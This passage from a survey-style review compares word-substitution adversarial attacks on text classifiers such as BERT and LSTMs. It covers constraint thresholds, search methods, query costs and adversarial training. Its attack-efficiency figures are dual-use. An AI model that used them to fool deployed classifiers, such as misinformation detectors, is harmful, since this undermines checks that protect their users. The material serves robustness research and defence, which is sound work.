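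With that fixed, they generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that the texts had kept their meaning. TFAdjusted also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

The largest allowed angle between an old word and its replacement fell from 60° to 26°. The sentence limit is 11.5°, compared with 28.6° in TextFooler's code, but the two sentence limits may not be comparable. According to the paper's appendix, the sentence vectors came from a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, while Morris and colleagues name USE in the notes to their code. If the appendix is right, they changed the encoder as well as the threshold, and two encoders can give quite different angles for the same pair of sentences.

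The stricter rules improved the texts and nearly stopped the attack.

| Dataset | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

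The success rate fell by 71 to 88 points. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered MR sentences dropped from 69.2% to 58.8%. The share of texts with new grammatical errors fell to zero, which is to be expected because LanguageTool both enforced the rule against them and counted the errors.

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That may overstate the models' robustness. The researchers chose the thresholds so that the texts that pass are good on average, but this doesn't show how many good texts the thresholds reject.

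The appendix shows ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, of which TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Some of the eight lost successes had changed the review's meaning. One replaced "hardly memorable" with "just memorable", and another replaced "a story powerful enough" with "a story pompous enough". But TFAdjusted also failed on a review where TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept. The share of reviews with a valid synonym attack is therefore probably higher than 10.6%.

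There is also an error in the other direction, because an average rating of about 4 leaves room for individual texts that people would reject. Later human studies took up this problem. Still, a threshold with some evidence behind it is better than one without. TextAttack's documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends that the whole field derive its thresholds from human evaluation.

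### Which constraint did the work?

Morris and colleagues removed the three constraints one at a time and reran TFAdjusted to see which constraint reduced the attack's success most. The table gives the success rates.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
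| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

Removing the word threshold raised the success rate by 63 points on average, removing the sentence threshold by 24, and removing the grammar checker by about 1. So the word threshold had the largest effect, and it was 0.5 in TextFooler's code but 0.7 in its paper.

The grammar checker had only a tiny effect, even though half of TextFooler's texts had new errors. This may be because a swap bad enough to break the grammar usually fails the word test anyway.

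The effects also overlap. On MR, the three separate gains add up to 61 points, well short of the roughly 80 points that separate TFAdjusted from TextFooler. Many swaps presumably fail both similarity tests, so they are still rejected when only one test is removed.

How much a constraint lowers an attack's success rate depends on how strict its threshold is. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's own sentence test, BERT's accuracy on MR under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. This raised the attack's success rate by 6 points, from 86.6% to 92.8%, whereas removing the stricter test from TFAdjusted raised its success rate by 18 points.

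### Does training on better examples help?

If TFAdjusted's texts are better, they might also make better training data. Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 sentences in the MR training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered sentences and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set of altered sentences, with the original labels, to a separate copy of the training set and trained BERT on each copy for ten epochs, using five random seeds.

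Training on TextFooler's sentences lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test reviews, and training on TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither effect was large. The comparison also mixes the quality of the altered sentences with their quantity, because they made up 43% of the training data for TextFooler and 8% for TFAdjusted. A run with 825 of TextFooler's sentences would have separated the effects of quality and quantity.

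Neither batch made BERT significantly harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues had found the same when they added 1,000 reviews altered by the genetic attack to the IMDB training set. Their LSTM learned to classify nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set.

Jin and colleagues had reported the opposite. When they trained BERT on TextFooler's examples, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. With 1,000 test sentences, the MR gain is about four and a half standard errors, so the choice of test sentences can't explain it.

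Variation between training runs might explain the discrepancy. Morris and colleagues saw large differences in robustness between random seeds, and even between successive passes of a single run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues trained one model on each version of the data and happened to get a more robust one. Nobody has confirmed this, but results from five seeds are better evidence than results from one.

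### Swapping the search methods

A two-by-two comparison by Morris and colleagues bears directly on TextFooler's lead. They ran TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic attack's genetic algorithm, each under TextFooler's constraints and under TFAdjusted's, against BERT on 1,000 sentences from MR.

| Search method | Success, TextFooler's constraints | Success, TFAdjusted's constraints | Queries, TextFooler's constraints | Queries, TFAdjusted's constraints |
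|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | 91.1% | 10.6% | 77 | 27 |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 12.0% | 3,226 | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm did better than greedy search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's higher published rate is misleading about which search is stronger. But switching the search method changed the rate by only 3.9 points under the loose constraints and 1.4 under the strict ones, while switching the constraints changed it by 80.5 points for greedy search and 83.0 for the genetic algorithm.

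The genetic algorithm succeeded more often without producing worse texts. Under the strict constraints, judges rated its texts 4.11 for meaning and greedy search's 4.06. (The 4.06 is for TFAdjusted on MR, for which the paper gives 4.18 elsewhere.) Both methods changed about 11% of the words.

But the genetic algorithm used 42 times as many queries as greedy search under TextFooler's constraints, and 164 times as many under TFAdjusted's. The stricter constraints lowered greedy search's query count but raised the genetic algorithm's, which more often ran to the end. Over 1,000 sentences, each additional success took about 81,000 extra queries under the loose constraints and about 315,000 under the strict ones. An attacker who pays per query would almost always do better to use greedy search on more texts.

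### How far does the result go?

The sample is large enough to support one of the two gaps between the search methods, and maybe not the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and each comes from n independent attempts, the standard error of the gap between them is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.1 points under TextFooler's constraints, so the gap of 3.9 points is more than three standard errors. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, the gap and the standard error are both 1.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

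That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both searches presumably attacked the same 1,000 sentences. In that case, only the sentences on which exactly one search succeeded help show which is better. If there are d such sentences, the standard error of the gap is roughly √d sentences. If the results were independent, d would be about 200, but two searches of the same small space should tend to succeed on the same sentences. If d were below about 50, a gap of 14 sentences would exceed two standard errors. Morris and colleagues report only the totals, so d is unknown. The genetic algorithm also makes random choices, so its figure could change a little in a second run.

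None of this changes the 80-point effect of the constraints. TextFooler's success rate on MR is 91.1% in the swap but 86.6% in the earlier comparison with TFAdjusted, so the runs must differ. The 86.6% follows exactly from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues published, (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0, and the rates for IMDB and Yelp match theirs in the same way. The earlier comparison therefore probably compares their original results with an attack rebuilt in TextAttack. The query counts support this, since TextFooler made 166 queries per MR sentence in the original paper and 77 in the swap. The two-by-two comparison avoids this problem and shows a slightly larger drop on MR, 80.5 points instead of 76.0.

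Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's lead came from more lenient constraints. The swap makes better search a very unlikely explanation, since greedy search lost under both sets of constraints. But it doesn't establish that leniency was the cause, because they didn't run either search under the genetic attack's own constraints. The published comparison also involved different victim models, different limits on text length and, for SNLI, different goals, which could also explain the lead.

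Some of TextFooler's rules are more lenient than the genetic attack's. For example, its word test requires a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5, while Morris and colleagues put the genetic attack's minimum at 0.75. But only TextFooler has a sentence test, and people rated its texts higher for meaning. The victim models and some of the texts were different in that study, so the ratings aren't conclusive, but they make it hard to argue that TextFooler won simply by accepting worse texts.

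The effect of search is small between these two methods, but both are good, and weaker searches can do much worse. Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with a baseline that applied the same mutation step greedily, without a population. The baseline fooled the victim model on 52% of IMDB reviews, while the full algorithm fooled it on 97%. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's word ranking with a random choice of words and held the share of changed words fixed, BERT's accuracy on MR under attack was 68.3% instead of 11.5%.

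There was also little room for improvement under TextFooler's constraints. Greedy search failed on only 8.9% of the sentences, so no search could have gained more than 8.9 points over it, and the genetic algorithm gained 3.9. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, the highest possible success rate is unknown. It is at least 12.0%, but a better search than either of these might succeed more often.

The comparison covers only one victim model and one dataset of short texts. A full-length review has far more possible combinations of word swaps, so greedy search might fall further behind, or the genetic algorithm might run out of rounds before finding a good combination. Yoo and colleagues tested more search methods on more datasets later the same year.

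## Which search method does best when the search space is fixed?

The particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues changed both the source of substitutes and the search method. To separate the two effects, they tested every combination of three sources and three search methods. The sources were the genetic attack's counter-fitted neighbours (filtered by a language model), WordNet and HowNet. The search methods were the genetic algorithm, PWWS ranking and particle swarm. An attack succeeded only if it produced a chosen wrong label and changed no more than 25% of the words. The table gives the success rates in percent.

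| Substitutes | Search | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, SNLI | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Genetic | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| Embeddings | PWWS ranking | 80.9 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 |
| Embeddings | Particle swarm | 96.9 | 78.5 | 50.9 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 53.1 |
| WordNet | Genetic | 95.5 | 73.0 | 51.4 | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 |
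| WordNet | PWWS ranking | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 98.7 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| HowNet | PWWS ranking | 95.2 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

The table omits HowNet with the genetic algorithm because its row in the published table repeats the figures for embeddings with particle swarm in all six columns. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, since the paper's quality measures for the two combinations differ.

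Particle swarm won every remaining comparison, with a success rate averaging 12 points above that of PWWS ranking. Switching from embeddings to HowNet raised the rate by 19 points for PWWS ranking and 15 for particle swarm. HowNet offered 11 to 14 substitutes per word, while embeddings offered three or four. The search method therefore mattered nearly as much as the search space in this grid, whereas in Morris and colleagues' swap the constraints accounted for about 80 points and the search method for four at most.

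Zang and colleagues also loosened the genetic attack's rules, allowing 20 neighbours per word instead of 8 and doubling the maximum distance between word vectors. The attack's success rate rose by 15 points on average, more than the 8 points from switching to particle swarm under the original rules. But the successful adversarial texts got worse. For BERT on SST-2, the share that human annotators still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

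Much of particle swarm's lead depends on which greedy method it is compared with. PWWS ranking fixes the order of the words in advance. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) reran Zang and colleagues' HowNet attack on the same three datasets and also tried ordinary greedy search, which reconsiders every unchanged word in each round. Greedy search averaged 87.3% and particle swarm 87.8%. Particle swarm's largest lead was 3.6 points, and greedy search was ahead on one of the six combinations. Particle swarm used between 1.4 and 17 times as many queries. In this space, then, a search needs to keep updating its choices but gains little from having a population.

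### Ten searches in fifteen scenarios

Yoo and colleagues carried out a larger comparison with TextAttack later in 2020. They tested greedy search, beam search with widths of 4 and 8, five versions of word importance ranking, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, using 1,000 texts from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. Each of these five combinations appears in three search spaces, which makes 15 scenarios:

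- Counter-fitted embeddings, with a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one, and a minimum BERTScore between the texts. BERTScore uses BERT's vectors to match each word in one text with its closest counterpart in the other.
- HowNet, with the same minimum BERTScore but no test of the individual words.
- WordNet, with a minimum USE similarity between the texts.

All three spaces require matching parts of speech and forbid changing stopwords. Yoo and colleagues set every similarity threshold to 0.9, following Morris and colleagues' finding that high thresholds preserve meaning better. But 0.9 is not equally strict for each measure. It allows an angle of up to 26° between two word vectors under cosine similarity and up to 18° between two sentence vectors under USE angular similarity, while BERTScore isn't an angle.

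The table gives the results for BERT. Each cell has the success rate in percent, followed by the average number of queries in brackets.

| Texts | Substitutes | Deletion ranking | PWWS ranking | Greedy | Beam, width 8 | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Embeddings | 33.7 (189) | 35.3 (259) | 39.5 (810) | 42.7 (5,546) | 37.6 (5,098) | 47.2 (20,279) |
| Yelp | WordNet | 54.3 (238) | 58.2 (395) | 63.2 (1,480) | 67.3 (9,674) | 62.1 (8,257) | 74.9 (28,971) |
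| Yelp | HowNet | 91.9 (364) | 95.1 (1,300) | 93.2 (3,668) | 95.6 (19,810) | 89.3 (11,015) | 96.6 (62,346) |
| MR | Embeddings | 17.0 (29) | 21.0 (41) | 20.6 (35) | 21.8 (175) | 21.8 (516) | 21.8 (2,413) |
| MR | WordNet | 54.0 (40) | 58.2 (71) | 59.4 (69) | 65.8 (303) | 65.6 (1,063) | 65.4 (2,078) |
| MR | HowNet | 53.6 (59) | 73.6 (205) | 78.6 (214) | 81.2 (632) | 80.0 (1,670) | 82.4 (2,039) |
| SNLI | Embeddings | 18.5 (22) | 19.8 (26) | 19.8 (7) | 20.1 (18) | 20.0 (78) | 20.1 (1,248) |
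| SNLI | WordNet | 46.7 (30) | 49.1 (42) | 49.6 (19) | 52.6 (49) | 52.2 (250) | 51.9 (975) |
| SNLI | HowNet | 84.8 (47) | 86.9 (116) | 87.3 (77) | 89.4 (125) | 89.0 (477) | 89.1 (398) |

On Yelp with embedding swaps, replacing deletion ranking with particle swarm raises the attack success rate from 33.7% to 47.2% but uses more than 100 times as many queries. Keeping greedy search and changing only the search space, from embeddings to HowNet, raises the rate from 39.5% to 93.2%.

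Across the whole benchmark, success rates varied much more with the search space than with the search method. Greedy search had an average success rate of 34% with embeddings, 65% with WordNet and 89% with HowNet, a range of 55 points. Averaged over the 15 scenarios, greedy search succeeded 5.3 points more often than deletion ranking, beam search with a width of 8 gained another 2.1 points, and particle swarm gained 1.2 more.

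The HowNet space is probably so productive because it doesn't limit how much a replacement may differ from the original word. One bad swap in a 150-word review hardly affects a score computed over the whole text, so most swaps pass a BERTScore minimum of 0.9.

For BERT, the choice of search made a large difference only on MR with HowNet, where deletion ranking reached 53.6% and greedy search 78.6%. This may be because BERTScore limits the number of changes when the text is short. A 20-word sentence may allow only one or two swaps, so a search that starts with the wrong word may not get to change a better one. PWWS ranking, which takes into account how well each word's best substitute works, scored only 5 points below greedy search in this case.

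### What the extra queries buy

Yoo and colleagues report that, on average, particle swarm beat beam search with a width of 8 by 1.2 points but used 6.3 times as many queries. Both figures vary widely across scenarios. Nearly all of the gain comes from Yelp, where particle swarm led by an average of 2.8 points. On the nine scenarios with short texts, it led by an average of 0.1 points.

Particle swarm needs more queries than beam search, especially on short texts. The average ratio of 6.3 leaves out an outlier, BERT on SNLI with embeddings, where beam search needed 18 queries and particle swarm 1,248. Including it raises the average to 10.8. Particle swarm therefore gains very little for its extra queries on short texts. On Yelp's long reviews, it used only 2.5 to 3.9 times as many queries as beam search, for a gain of 0.2 to 7.6 points.

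According to the table's caption, the query counts are averages per successfully attacked text, so they apparently exclude failed attacks, which tend to use the most queries. Greedy search's average of 7 queries on SNLI therefore can't be used to estimate how many queries it takes to attack 1,000 SNLI pairs, since about 800 of those attacks failed.

Comparing methods at the same query budget is fairer in this respect. Yoo and colleagues plotted the success rate against the maximum number of queries per text, up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods were ahead at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind.

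SNLI was an exception, because ranking the words took more queries than it saved. With embeddings, deletion ranking needed 22 queries on average, compared with 5 for random order and 7 for greedy search, which skips the ranking. The second sentence of an SNLI pair has only eight or nine words, so the ranking probably scored the first sentence as well.

The number of queries grows with text length roughly as the formulas predict. A Yelp review is about seven times as long as an MR sentence. With embeddings and BERT, deletion ranking used 6.5 times as many queries on Yelp as on MR, which is close to linear growth. Greedy search used 23 times as many, fewer than the roughly 50 times that quadratic growth would imply, presumably because most successful attacks stop early.

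Random order did surprisingly well with embeddings or WordNet, where it was less than one point behind deletion ranking on average, but with HowNet it was 9 points behind. Ranking by gradient was also inconsistent. It matched deletion ranking with embeddings, but on SNLI with HowNet it reached 68.4%, compared with 82.6% for random order.

### Is the genetic algorithm worse than greedy search?

Yoo and colleagues conclude that PWWS and the genetic algorithm are often worse than "simple greedy methods" in both success and speed. They are right about the genetic algorithm's speed, since it used more queries than greedy search in all 15 scenarios, but their claim about success needs qualifying.

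The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than greedy search in 10 of the 15 scenarios, including all nine on MR and SNLI but only one of the six on Yelp. In each round, the genetic algorithm mutates one randomly chosen word per text, so 20 rounds may not be enough to find the right swaps in a long review. Greedy search examines every word before each change.

The genetic algorithm beat beam search with a width of 8 in one scenario, tied with it in two and lost to it in 12. It also used more queries in 11 scenarios. Yoo and colleagues fairly describe the genetic algorithm as generally worse than this simpler method.

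These results are consistent with Morris and colleagues' swap, in which the genetic algorithm beat a greedy search that ranked the words first, as TextFooler does. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, the genetic algorithm also beat deletion ranking in 14 of 15 scenarios, all except BERT on Yelp with HowNet. The findings seem to conflict because "greedy" is used both for a search that ranks the words once and for one that tries them all again in every round.

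Many of the gaps are too small to mean much on their own. With 500 MR texts, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is a single text. The genetic algorithm's only win over beam search, 39.0% to 38.6% against the LSTM, is a difference of two texts. If two success rates near 50% came from independent samples of 500, the standard error of their difference would be 3.2 points. The real error is smaller because every search attacked the same texts, but it can't be calculated because Yoo and colleagues don't report which texts each search solved.

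The genetic algorithm and particle swarm also make random choices, so their results vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran each method ten times, the standard deviation was at most 0.4 points for particle swarm but reached 1.1 points for the genetic algorithm. Some of the genetic algorithm's ten wins over greedy search are well within that range, but its 6.2-point win on MR with WordNet, a difference of 31 texts, is much larger.

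The evidence against PWWS ranking is also mixed. PWWS ranking used more queries than greedy search in eight scenarios, all with short texts. Its success rate was 1.5 points lower on average, based on the table (Yoo and colleagues give 2.5%). But for BERT on Yelp with HowNet, it succeeded more often than greedy search, 95.1% to 93.2%, with about a third of the queries. It is a reasonable choice for long texts with many substitutes.

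### Quality and the recommendations

Yoo and colleagues compared the quality of the altered texts only on inputs where every search method had succeeded. Beam search changed the fewest words. For BERT on Yelp with embeddings, beam search with a width of 8 changed 3.2% of the words, greedy search 3.4%, the genetic algorithm 5.1%, particle swarm 6.6% and deletion ranking 6.9%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose by 20% with beam search and 47% with particle swarm.

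Greedy search was nearly as good as beam search on these quality measures. The sample favours easy texts because it includes only those on which even random order succeeded.

Particle swarm did poorly here, although Zang and colleagues had found the opposite. Against an LSTM on IMDB in their HowNet space, particle swarm changed 3.7% of the words and PWWS ranking changed 4.9%. Against an LSTM on Yelp in Yoo and colleagues' HowNet space, particle swarm changed 5.0% and PWWS ranking changed 2.6%. The texts and rules differ, and Zang and colleagues averaged over only the texts each attack succeeded on, but the implementation may also explain part of the discrepancy. One version of TextAttack's code seems to move particles the wrong way. If Yoo and colleagues ran that version, their benchmark underestimates particle swarm.

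They recommend beam search for inputs of a sentence or two, and word importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. Beam search or particle swarm suits someone who wants the highest success rate on long texts and doesn't mind the extra computation. TextAttack's documentation page *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* gives much the same advice.

The advice on long texts is sound if queries are limited. For short texts, greedy search is underrated. On MR and SNLI, it averaged only 2.1 points below beam search while using between a fifth and three fifths as many queries.

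### Searches that can change their minds

None of the searches in the benchmark could change a word more than once. Liu and colleagues removed that limitation with a local search. At each step, it considers substituting an unchanged word, restoring a changed word, or replacing one substitute with another. It makes the change that raises the score most and stops when no single change raises it.

In the example "The charming actors deliver lively dialogue", greedy search failed because it could not undo its replacement of "charming" with "delightful". Local search would start with the same replacement. But if it later added "animated" and "talk", it could restore "charming" and keep the other two replacements, which together make the attack succeed.

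Liu and colleagues replaced the search method in five published attacks with local search, keeping each attack's substitutes. They tested 26 combinations of task, dataset and victim, and attacked every suitable text that the victim had classified correctly, not just a sample. Local search had a higher success rate than the original search in 25 of the 26 combinations.

| Attack and victim | Original search | Local search |
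|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT on MR | 78.6% (128 queries) | 92.9% (614) |
| TextFooler, BERT on SNLI | 88.9% (69) | 95.9% (279) |
| PWWS, LSTM on IMDB | 87.8% (153) | 92.3% (579) |
| Genetic, LSTM on IMDB | 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| Particle swarm, BERT on SST-2 | 89.4% (1,642) | 89.6% (344) |
| Particle swarm, BERT on IMDB | 94.8% (5,375) | 94.2% (4,332) |

Local search thus succeeded more often than the ranking methods but used more queries, and it used fewer queries than the population methods. Its 14-point gain over TextFooler's search on MR may be somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues counted any result with more than 25% of its words changed as a failure. That rule hurts a search like TextFooler's, which tends to change more words than necessary.

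Liu and colleagues also checked whether the score is submodular, the condition for greedy search's guarantee. Only one of the 300 texts they tested, 100 of them with BERT as the victim, met the strict condition. But a text can fail it by a tiny margin. In their printed example, a swap raised the score by 0.0000029 on its own and by 0.0000048 after another swap. The score may still be approximately submodular, as Yoo and colleagues had suggested for transformers, and this would help explain why plain greedy search comes so close to more elaborate methods.

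### Learning from the queries already made

Other researchers tried to reduce the number of queries. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) speeds up word ranking with a separate attention model, trained on other data, that estimates which words matter, and with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar items, so that the attack needn't query the victim about every word. Without the hashing, the attack needed 37% more queries, and without the attention model it needed 20% more. The paper compares its attack with each older attack in the older attack's own search space.

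Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, followed the same practice with a different kind of search, Bayesian optimisation. Their attack fits a statistical model to the texts it has already tried and uses it to predict the scores of untried ones. The model assumes that two texts s and s′ have similar scores if they share most of their words:

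k(s, s′) = σ² × exp(−Σ 1/β_i), summing over the positions i where the words differ

Here k is the assumed covariance between the two scores, σ² sets its overall scale, and a small β_i means that changing the word at position i can alter the score a lot. The attack re-estimates the β values as results come in, which in effect corrects its word ranking. It then queries the texts with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far. Once a text fools the victim model, the attack uses more queries to look for a successful text with fewer changes.

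TextFooler posed a problem for this comparison because its sentence check depends on the swaps already made, so its search space changes during the attack. Lee and colleagues therefore built a version that tests each substitute once, in the original sentence. The change barely affected the success rate on MR, which was 89.2%, compared with 88.7% for the normal version. This version doesn't check combinations of individually acceptable swaps, but that applies equally to both searches.

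| Space and texts (BERT) | Original search | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet, AG News | PWWS: 57.1% (367 queries) | 77.4% (217) |
| WordNet, MR | PWWS: 82.0% (143) | 88.3% (94) |
| Embeddings, MR | TextFooler: 89.2% (115) | 95.7% (67) |
| HowNet, MR | Particle swarm: 90.9% (6,299) | 90.9% (403) |
| HowNet, IMDB | Particle swarm: 100.0% (113,343) | 100.0% (352) |

Each comparison used 500 texts, which would be a small sample for detecting a narrow gap. On AG News, however, Lee and colleagues report that PWWS fooled BERT on 267 texts, Bayesian optimisation on 363, and both on 262. PWWS alone therefore succeeded on 5 texts and Bayesian optimisation alone on 101. The difference of 96 texts is about nine standard errors.

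In six of nine comparisons in HowNet spaces, Bayesian optimisation and particle swarm had exactly the same success rate, though they search very differently. The simplest explanation is that both had found nearly every solvable text, so a better search could do little more than save queries. In TextFooler's space, a better search could still raise the success rate. Bayesian optimisation reached 95.7% on MR, so at least that share of the texts was solvable, and TextFooler's own search solved at most 93% of the solvable ones.

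Three groups have replaced TextFooler's search with a stronger one while keeping its rules for attacking BERT on MR. Morris and colleagues' replacement gained 3.9 points, Bayesian optimisation gained 6.5 and local search gained 14.4. Better search helps, but even the largest gain is much smaller than the 55-point difference between greedy search's results in the loosest and tightest search spaces that Yoo and colleagues tested.

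### A cheap search for adversarial training

To train a model on examples that fool it, a defender needs thousands of them and has to generate new ones as the model changes. Speed therefore matters more than finding successful attacks on the last few texts. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) built an attack called A2T for this purpose and used the 2020 benchmark to choose its search method. They chose gradient ranking for its speed. It requires access to the model's gradients, which the defender has.

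On 1,000 IMDB reviews with BERT, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, or nearly five hours. Replacing its deletion ranking with gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds. A2T took 5,988 seconds, but part of the further reduction comes from a lighter sentence encoder, which changes the constraints.

The benchmark supports A2T's use of gradient ranking for embedding swaps, where it came within half a point of deletion ranking on Yelp. It gives less support to the A2T variant that takes substitutes from BERT, because the benchmark didn't cover that source. Gradient ranking also did badly with HowNet's larger sets of substitutes. A2T's adversarial examples take little compute to generate, and training on them reduced the success rate of the same attack by as much as 70%. It usually also helped against TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and particle swarm.

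### Do recent papers fix the space and the budget?

Recent papers vary in how closely they follow Yoo and colleagues' design. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) is close to it. The paper compares ways of selecting the next word to change, using the same WordNet replacement procedure and the same 1,000 texts per dataset for each, and reports average query counts alongside success rates. It sets no common query budget, but readers can at least attribute differences in results to the selection method.

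*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) extends a beam search attack by allowing it to delete words and by ranking words with LIME, which estimates each word's influence by fitting a simple model to the victim's outputs. LIME changes the search method, but deletion enlarges the search space, so the combined result can't show which change helped.

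Giving every attack the same query budget isn't enough to compare their search methods fairly. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) capped every attack at 10 queries. On two datasets for detecting sensitive information, TextFooler and PWWS fooled the victim model on none of the texts, while Q-faker succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3%. TextFooler and PWWS query the victim about each word before making their first swap, so on most texts they would have run out of queries before changing anything. Q-faker works on a surrogate model. It also keeps only the first half of the text and has the language model GPT-2 write the rest, which is a far looser standard for a valid change than swapping synonyms.

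Two papers from 2026 compare attacks that use only the victim's label. *LBA* (2026) reports that its own method led on MR and Yelp across a range of query budgets. *PivotAttack* (2026) uses a main budget of 100 queries and tests others from 50 to 500. Against one of its victims, it succeeded on 50.6% of MR texts, compared with 48.3% and 44.9% for two rivals, and its lead on MR grew with the budget. A common budget makes these figures much easier to interpret than the 2019 figures, but they measure the search alone only if the attacks also share their substitutes and constraints.

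The tight budget also makes long reviews harder to attack than single sentences, although they are easier to attack when queries are unlimited. With 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded on only 16.8% of Yelp reviews, a third of its rate on MR. That budget is too small to test even one change to each word of a typical review.

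## Does the search method matter when few substitutions are allowed?

Strict constraints can limit a search as severely as a small query budget. If only a few words in a sentence have an acceptable substitute, a sophisticated search and a simple one will try much the same texts. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) encountered this in *Don't Search for a Search Method* when they tried to adapt a successful attack on image classifiers to text. They found that random word swaps performed almost as well as both their new search and most of the established ones.

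### Estimating a gradient from neighbouring words

The image attack, ZOO (for "zeroth order optimisation"), estimates gradients with only black-box access. To measure the effect of pixel i, it queries the victim about two copies of the image x, one with that pixel raised by a small amount μ and one with it lowered by μ:

derivative ≈ [f(x + μe_i) − f(x − μe_i)] / 2μ

Here f is the victim's output, and e_i is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else.

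An attacker can't raise a word by a small amount. Berger and colleagues' version, DiscreteZOO, therefore estimates the gradient from real words that lie nearby among the counter-fitted embeddings:

1. It ranks the words of the text by replacing each with an unknown token, then takes them in that order.
2. For each word, it samples up to 10 allowed neighbours and queries the victim about each. If one of them changes the label, the attack ends there.
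3. Otherwise, it adds up the directions from the word to its neighbours. Each direction counts in proportion to the change in score per unit of distance, so neighbours that lowered the score push the other way.
4. It moves the word's vector along the result, picks the nearest existing word, and keeps that word unless it lowers the score.

Suppose the word lies at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional space. A neighbour at (1, 0) raises the score by 0.2, and one at (0, 1) lowers it by 0.1. The estimated direction is (0.2, −0.1), which points towards the first neighbour and away from the second. Following this direction can help only if the victim's representation of words changes smoothly across the attacker's embedding space, which Berger and colleagues had to assume.

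### Baselines that barely search

They compared DiscreteZOO with the methods in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark and with four much simpler baselines. The random baseline goes through the words once in random order, tries one random substitute for each, and keeps it unless the score falls. A second baseline always tries the closest allowed substitute, and a third always tries the farthest, which should be the best choice if all the allowed words are equally acceptable. The fourth, random with continued sampling, goes through the text repeatedly until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

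These heuristics query the victim after each swap and undo swaps that lower the score, which makes continued sampling a simple hill-climbing search. The abstract's phrase "without querying the target function" is true only of how they choose a substitute.

The attacks targeted BERT models trained on MR and SNLI. The constrained test used the most restrictive of the benchmark's three search spaces, which took substitutes from counter-fitted word embeddings and required two similarity scores to be at least 0.9.

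| Method | MR success | MR queries | SNLI success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest substitute | 11.1% | 5 | 7.9% |
| Random substitute | 11.5% | 5 | 10.1% |
| Farthest substitute | 12.3% | 5 | 11.6% |
| Random order, best substitute | 16.8% | 13 | 18.3% |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0% | 30 | 18.7% |
| Random, continued sampling | 17.3% | 15 | 18.7% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% | 33 | 21.2% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 19.9% |
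| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 20.1% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 20.0% |

On MR, continued sampling matched deletion ranking with half the queries. Particle swarm gained 4.7 points but used about 160 times as many queries as continued sampling. On SNLI, a single random substitute per word took about 3 queries, greedy search 7, deletion ranking 26 and particle swarm 1,262.

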